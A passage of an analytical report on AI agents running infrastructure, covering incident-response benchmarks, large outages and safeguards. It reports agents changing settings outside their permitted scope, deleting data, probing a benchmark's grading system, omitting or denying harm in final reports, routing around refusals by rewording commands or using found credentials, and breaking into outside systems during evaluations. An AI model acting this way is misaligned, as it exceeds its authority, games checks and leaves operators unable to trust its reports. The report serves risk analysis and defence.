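*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave ten more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a stricter test of 20 tasks on an online shop, a business-management program and an imitation of the workplace chat service Slack. Each agent had an hour. After it finished, the benchmark measured the service under traffic for three minutes, then restarted it or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair would last. Any change outside the task's permitted list also counted as a failure.

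GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, about 64% at its best setting. Each setting had 60 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 52% to 75%, and the range is probably wider because the trials reuse the same 20 tasks. Across all models and settings, agents passed 1,052 of 3,000 trials (35%).

Agents typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the 672 failures occurred only because the service hadn't recovered when the agent declared success, for example because a backlog was still clearing. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent made further changes after the right one.

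Giving the models more time to reason hardly helped. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial rose to 2.3 times as much. The error range for this change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so there may be no benefit.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with full administrator rights on 12 tasks, some of which used physical servers. The best of 18 combinations of agent and model scored an average of 89.2% with partial credit (standard error 5.6 points) and completed 28 of 36 attempts perfectly.

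Across all 18 combinations, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards. The clean-up checks came from just two tasks, so the last figure is weak evidence of a general problem.

### Repairs that do harm

In 448 of Fu and colleagues' 3,000 trials (about 15%), the agent failed after changing a setting that was not on the permitted list. Of the 439 cases with detailed records, 261 involved a setting in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 involved a protected database setting. Many such changes might do no damage, but an operator would have to find and check them.

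Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measured damage to users directly. They ran the same schedule of about 60 overlapping faults with and without an agent, and counted requests that failed or took too long:

degradation level = 100% × (bad requests with the agent) / (bad requests without it).

If 240 requests go wrong without an agent and 120 go wrong with one, the level is 50%. If 300 go wrong with the agent, the level is 125%, and users would have been better off if the agent had not intervened.

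Tian and colleagues tested nine AI methods, each with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The levels ranged from 77.4% to 150.5%. Six of the 18 combinations exceeded 100%, as did a simple script without AI (111%). No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended.

These percentages can differ by several points by chance. One agent, ORBIT, made no changes and still scored 92.8% and 98.6%. Another, OpsMem, scored 124.3% with Kimi K2.5 after only five actions in three runs, so either one of those actions was very harmful or chance can produce even larger differences.

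The worst level, 150.5%, came from a method that took 68 actions, nearly all within the services that the incident could affect, so staying within that scope doesn't guarantee that an agent helps. Another agent took 34.9% of its actions outside that scope. No agent attempted a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole test environment.

Vague instructions make mistakes about scope more likely. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 prompts, with 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of a software project. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, "the old one" in an instruction to remove something might refer to several objects.

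Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted involved the wrong target or too broad an action. The paper's abstract omits the condition that the agent acted, which makes the problem sound more common. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, and wording that signalled greater potential damage barely made agents more cautious. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because only one version in 32 was fully explicit and the researchers had turned off requests for confirmation. Still, engineers often give vague instructions to colleagues who know the system and can ask what they mean.

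Destructive commands were rarer. *InfraBench* reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the test's own grading system, three destroyed files or data, and two disabled a security feature. *InfraBench* cautions that these counts don't give a calibrated risk rate, partly because many logs were missing.

Counting obviously dangerous commands can also miss harm from ordinary ones. In one database task, opening the database before copying its log of recent changes could discard information needed for recovery. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once while still diagnosing the problem.

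Operators can't rely on the agent to report such damage. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported accidents in simulated systems. In its final message, the agent omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%) with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 (37%) with GPT-5.6 Luna. The Luna sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 51%. Agents also gave unreliable accounts after the PocketOS and Replit deletions.

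### What the simulations leave out

The largest system in *Incident-Arena* has 45 services and runs on one rented machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, whereas AWS's EC2 had to renew its registration of every physical server in a region. A small simulation can reproduce the mechanism of a congestive collapse, as SREGym does, but an agent might handle it there with a method that is far too slow for a real region.

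The tests are also small, so a wrong change can break one application at most. At a cloud provider, the same mistake could affect millions of customers. The tests therefore give some idea of how often agents make bad changes, but very little idea of how far those changes would spread.

Hidden dependencies are even harder to simulate, because researchers choose the applications and can trace how their parts connect. Tian and colleagues measured which services each fault affected, one fault at a time. Before October 2025, a simulation of AWS would probably have left out Redshift's reliance on a login function in Virginia, because AWS's design was supposed to avoid such links. *InfraBench* didn't test any managed cloud services, where part of the system belongs to the provider and the customer can't see it.

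Agents in these tests also usually have working monitoring and a working connection to the system, unlike Facebook's engineers in 2021.

Simulations can also make agents look worse than they are. Sixty faults in an hour is far more than most operators face, and Tian and colleagues gave each agent less than two minutes per turn. One agent repaired only 0.6% of faults in the full test, but half of them when there were just five and they didn't disappear by themselves. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also weren't the strongest models available.

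Few of these tests compare AI agents with people. In one that does, a database benchmark called DBA-Bench that Fu and colleagues cite, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%. *Incident-Arena* did not test people, so it is unclear how often experienced engineers given the same hour and instructions would have changed a setting that was off limits.

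## What the outages imply for AI agents with the same permissions

Tests give some idea of how often AI agents make bad changes, and the large outages show how far one bad change can spread. Together they suggest that even an agent that is only trying to finish its task could make a mistake as damaging as CrowdStrike's. The damage from a change depends heavily on what the change can reach, many agents work with an engineer's access, and agents can make far more changes than engineers do.

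### Accidents without a motive

Nobody wanted any of the large outages. Facebook's command had the harmless purpose of assessing capacity, Cloudflare's engineers were protecting customers from a security flaw, and the customer at Azure Front Door had only changed its own settings. A rough formula separates the things that made these mistakes so costly:

expected harm per change = chance that the change is bad × machines affected × harm per machine.

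An agent that makes one bad change in 10,000, with each change reaching 10 million machines, causes as much expected harm per change as an agent that makes one bad change in 10, with each reaching 10,000 machines. Good intentions can make a bad change less likely, but they don't reduce the number of machines that receive it.

The outages were accidents, so they probably understate what a hostile agent with the same access could do. An attacker would pick the busiest hour, break the repair tools first and attack again after the repair.

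The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, holds that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". This is a good working rule but slightly too strong. The Azure customer had very few privileges but still helped cause an outage, because the software it shared with everyone else had a defect.

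The AWS outage of October 2025 is the closest precedent for AI agents, because the DNS automation chose and made its changes without human involvement. Constellation Research compared the automation to AI agents that week in *AWS delivers outage post mortem* (2025), and asked what would happen when agents make a problem worse in the same way.

### Borrowed permissions

Coding agents often run under the account of the engineer who started them, as Kiro reportedly did at AWS. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how an agent can end up with too much access without anyone intending it. An organisation grants broad permissions to avoid delays, reviews them only when it first installs the agent, and then connects other agents that trust the first one. Some systems also check permissions once at startup and keep relying on the result, the same mistake the AWS program made when it relied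 on an out-of-date check of its DNS plan.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires, and using agents only for low-risk work. The operations agents that AWS and Microsoft sell already use separate accounts, so companies can stop running agents with an engineer's permissions.

Engineers also don't always have permission to push a change worldwide. Cloudflare now releases most internal settings in steps, and an agent using the same system would have to follow them too. None of the known agent accidents involved access to a worldwide distribution system. So although it is well established that agents borrow permissions, it is much less clear that any agent has borrowed permissions that could cause a global outage.

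### Ten times as many changes

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week, and 1 in 10,000 is both faulty and approved by the checks. The numbers are made up. The company can then expect

1,000 × 52 × 1/10,000 = 5.2

faulty changes a year to get through. If agents increase the number of changes tenfold and nothing else improves, about 52 will get through, or one a week.

The 1 in 10,000 could come from engineers getting 1% of changes wrong and the checks missing 1% of those mistakes. To stay at five a year, the company would then need agents that get only 0.1% of changes wrong, or checks that miss only 0.1% of mistakes. If the extra work instead tires reviewers and they miss 2% of mistakes, the total rises to 104.

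Most faulty changes do little harm, but the more often serious ones occur, the less time engineers have to repair each one. A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 53 minutes a year. If five faults take down the whole service in a year, engineers have about ten minutes to fix each one, and with 52 faults they have about one minute. Cloudflare took 25 minutes to fix its December 2025 outage, which was fast compared with the other large outages.

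Google's *Introduction*, a chapter of its book on running large services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. But it claims that releases can become faster and safer if automation rolls changes out gradually, detects problems quickly and reverses them. Programs also avoid the fatigue and inattention that people develop when doing repetitive work. An agent might split one large change into ten small ones, which would increase the number of changes tenfold without adding much risk. The calculation therefore describes the risk of speeding up changes while leaving everything else the same.

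The rush to fix security flaws that AI tools find may already be an example. The Stack's *The smallest Patch Tuesday of the rest of your life* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Microsoft had released more patches that year than in 2024 and 2025 combined. In November it fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a count in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

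A spokesperson for Senator Warner's team linked that month's bank outages to botched patches (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, also blamed patching "on much larger scale" (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its premises, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Is it AI?*. Both explanations could be true if a patch introduced or exposed the bug, but Chase hasn't said so.

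In these cases AI tools found the flaws, and people apparently still approved the fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the number of updates to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Fixes for old flaws may become less frequent, but agents that write new code would keep the number of changes high.

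Companies could also roll out most fixes more slowly. The Business Times quotes Josh Bressers, of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Nobody can be sure in advance which vulnerabilities attackers will choose, and some attacks go unnoticed, but at that rate a large majority of patches could probably have gone through a normal staged rollout.

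### An agent can keep trying

An AI agent that is blocked can look for another way to reach its goal, which the programs in these outages did not do. When one of AWS's Enactors found an endpoint locked, it waited and tried again without looking for another way to change the record. If Facebook's audit tool had worked, it would have blocked the command, and no program would have reissued it in a different form.

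An agent may try to get around a refusal by rewording the command, trying another tool, or using a credential it finds, as the agent at PocketOS did. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during evaluations.

Persistence weakens a validator. Suppose a validator misses 1% of bad changes, and an agent responds to each refusal by submitting a different bad version. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions gets through is

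1 − 0.99^k.

If an automated check wrongly approves 1% of faulty changes and each attempt is independent, an agent that keeps submitting faulty versions has about an 18% chance of getting one approved within 20 attempts. The agent may not intend to deceive anyone, since it may believe that each version fixes the problem. A simple remedy is to suspend the agent after a few refusals and call a person. A limit of three attempts reduces the chance to about 3%.

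A validator can also improve an agent's work, because a useful error message may lead the agent to correct the change. The 18% figure applies only if every version of the change is still bad.

Agents also often fail to notice the damage they have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploit demonstrations involving agents and files. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. An ordinary program may carry on too, but it repeats a few fixed actions, while an agent can make new changes on top of the damage.

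Flexibility could have helped in the AWS outage, though. All three Enactors got stuck because their code couldn't handle an empty rollback record. An agent might have noticed that the database had no addresses and restored a recent list, or at least told an engineer what was wrong.

### Copies that make the same mistake

A company with too many changes for people to review may have a second agent review the first agent's changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend redundant agents that check one another. Under their recommendation, moderate-risk actions need approval from several agents, and high-risk actions also need a person's approval. Agents check one another poorly if they are copies of one model, because they can share a false assumption and fail together, as several validators can.

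*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by asking 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was 0.591 for two different models.

If N answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

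N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. For 30 answers from one model, this is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.10. Asking the model 29 more times therefore adds very little. With a correlation of 0.591, 30 answers are worth about 1.65, so using different models helps less than one might hope.

Estimating a quantity is different from reviewing a configuration change, and larger models may behave differently. But there is little reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when two models both got a question wrong on a set of mostly multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from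 the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.

A second review by the same model still has some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* measured a 52.2% overlap between the findings of separate reviews by one model. If two reviews together reported 100 different findings, about 52 would appear in both and 48 in only one. However, the defects most likely to cause an outage are those that both reviews miss, and the overlap doesn't show how many there are because it covers only reported findings.

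*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI reviewers need something fixed to check against, such as a specification that a program can test. It cites an experiment on chip-design code in which a second agent accepted the first one's errors. However, a specification helps only if it is correct, and CrowdStrike's definitions file contained an error.

Agents at different companies could also make the same mistake. If thousands of companies use agents based on the same model, and that model is wrong about a common database setting, many of them could be affected in the same week. An update to the model would also change all of those agents at once. The combined damage could be widespread even if each agent had limited permissions. This is speculation, since no known outage has happened this way, but a company that limits only its own agents wouldn't be protected from its suppliers'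 mistakes.

### Reasons to worry less

The known agent accidents have been far smaller than the large outages. By the evening of the CrowdStrike outage, airlines had cancelled more than 3,000 flights within, into or out of the United States, and Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had cancelled all its non-urgent surgery, according to WSGW's *What to know as Microsoft clients hit by massive global outages*. An AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company, which recovered the data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

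There is good evidence that agents haven't yet caused a global disaster, but it does little to show that they couldn't. If the damage depends on how many systems an agent can reach, an agent with access to one company's database should cause accidents that affect only that company. Agents' accidents may also have been small because large operators have been careful about what they let agents touch. In that case the danger is real but the operators are already managing it, and the important question is whether they will stay careful as agents become more useful.

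Agents may also prevent outages. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official, told The Business Times that AI lets companies find ten times as many vulnerabilities. She considers it more valuable to defenders than to attackers. The defects behind the large outages were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, such as a missing check on the length of a list. An agent that continuously reviews code could plausibly find many of these before anything triggers them.

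Faster repair is a weaker reason for optimism. A service with 5.2 two-hour outages a year is down for 10.4 hours. If it had ten times as many outages, agents would have to cut the average repair to 12 minutes to keep the total the same. Agents might have shortened Cloudflare's two-hour search for the bad bot file, but they couldn't have restarted millions of crashed Windows computers that had no working connection. Even the best model in recent tests failed about a third of its repairs on small simulated systems.

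### Misaligned or badly permissioned

After an accident, people disagree about whether to blame the agent or its access. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something its developers or users don't want, and it has too much access if it can do things its task doesn't require.

Amazon said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem as the Kiro outage. A database specialist made a similar point about PocketOS in Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius* (2026). People had built a system in which one command could change both the test and live environments, and the agent made a mistake that people have often made. He concluded that both people and agents need guardrails.

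The reply that any tool with broad access can cause a disaster is largely right, but it doesn't refute the argument from the outages, because an AI agent with broad access is such a tool. It also doesn't account for how quickly and how often an agent acts, which gives colleagues little time to notice a mistake.

PocketOS founder Jer Crane defended his setup as exactly what the vendors tell developers to use, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* blames the technology, which it calls powerful but immature. Its main example is the week of outages at Amazon's online shop. The six-hour outage that week had no reported AI involvement, so it is a poor example of what immature AI does.

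With narrower access, Kiro couldn't have deleted a live environment, however badly it reasoned. Either narrower access or a more obedient agent would have saved PocketOS's data, because the agent broke written rules and used a token meant for something else. An engineer who did that would have to answer for it, even if the company had been careless with the token. Neither change would have stopped Amazon's tool from giving bad advice based on an outdated wiki, because the tool was trying to help and took no action itself.

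Most known agent accidents are better described as problems with the agent's permissions than with its behavior. That description is also more useful, because a company can inspect and reduce an agent's permissions today but has no comparable way to confirm that the agent will always behave well. The two problems interact, however, because an agent that searches for credentials needs tighter access than one that doesn't.

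*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public cases, treats agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials, tools and delegated authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents partly by how much the agent led the task. It examines how failures between people and agents change as agents get more autonomy. According to the paper, nobody had studied this systematically before.

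Neither label fits the large outages well. CrowdStrike had the access it needed to send rules to all its customers and wanted the rules to work, but its software had a hidden defect.

### What three safeguards would have changed

Narrow credentials give an agent access only to what its task needs. Facebook might have kept part of its backbone running if no single command had been allowed to act on all of it. CrowdStrike could have used a credential that released a file only to a first group of computers, and issued a credential for the next group after the first stayed healthy. On the day of that outage, the analyst Dean Bubley told RCR Wireless that companies should deploy updates rapidly but not everywhere simultaneously (*Botched software, crappy computers, hybrid clouds*, 2024). A limited credential prevents an agent from deploying everywhere at once, even if it is trying to finish quickly.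 Narrow credentials wouldn't have prevented the Azure Front Door outage of 29 October 2025, which began with a customer who already had narrow access.

Requiring a second person's approval might have prevented the smaller Azure Front Door outage on 9 October 2025, when engineers manually bypassed the protection system. A colleague could have asked why the system had blocked the data. At CrowdStrike, a colleague would probably have consulted the same definitions file and approved the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and gives system resets and deletions of critical records as examples. Approval also takes time, so an operator might reasonably let one person reverse a recent change without it.

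**Delayed deletion** hides data at first and erases it only after a waiting period. It would probably have prevented the AWS outage, because the old DNS plan would have stayed in use until another Enactor installed a newer one. A delay could have worsened the Azure Front Door outage on 29 October, because a background deletion caused the crash, which would have appeared even later in the rollout. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect files that an agent overwrites, so a system needs to keep old versions as well. Writing was the most common operation in the cases that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected, at 44% against 39% for deletion.

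None of these safeguards would have helped much in the Microsoft 365 outage of 2026, in which engineers with proper access released a fix that had passed its tests. Microsoft would still have needed better load tests if an agent had written and released the fix.
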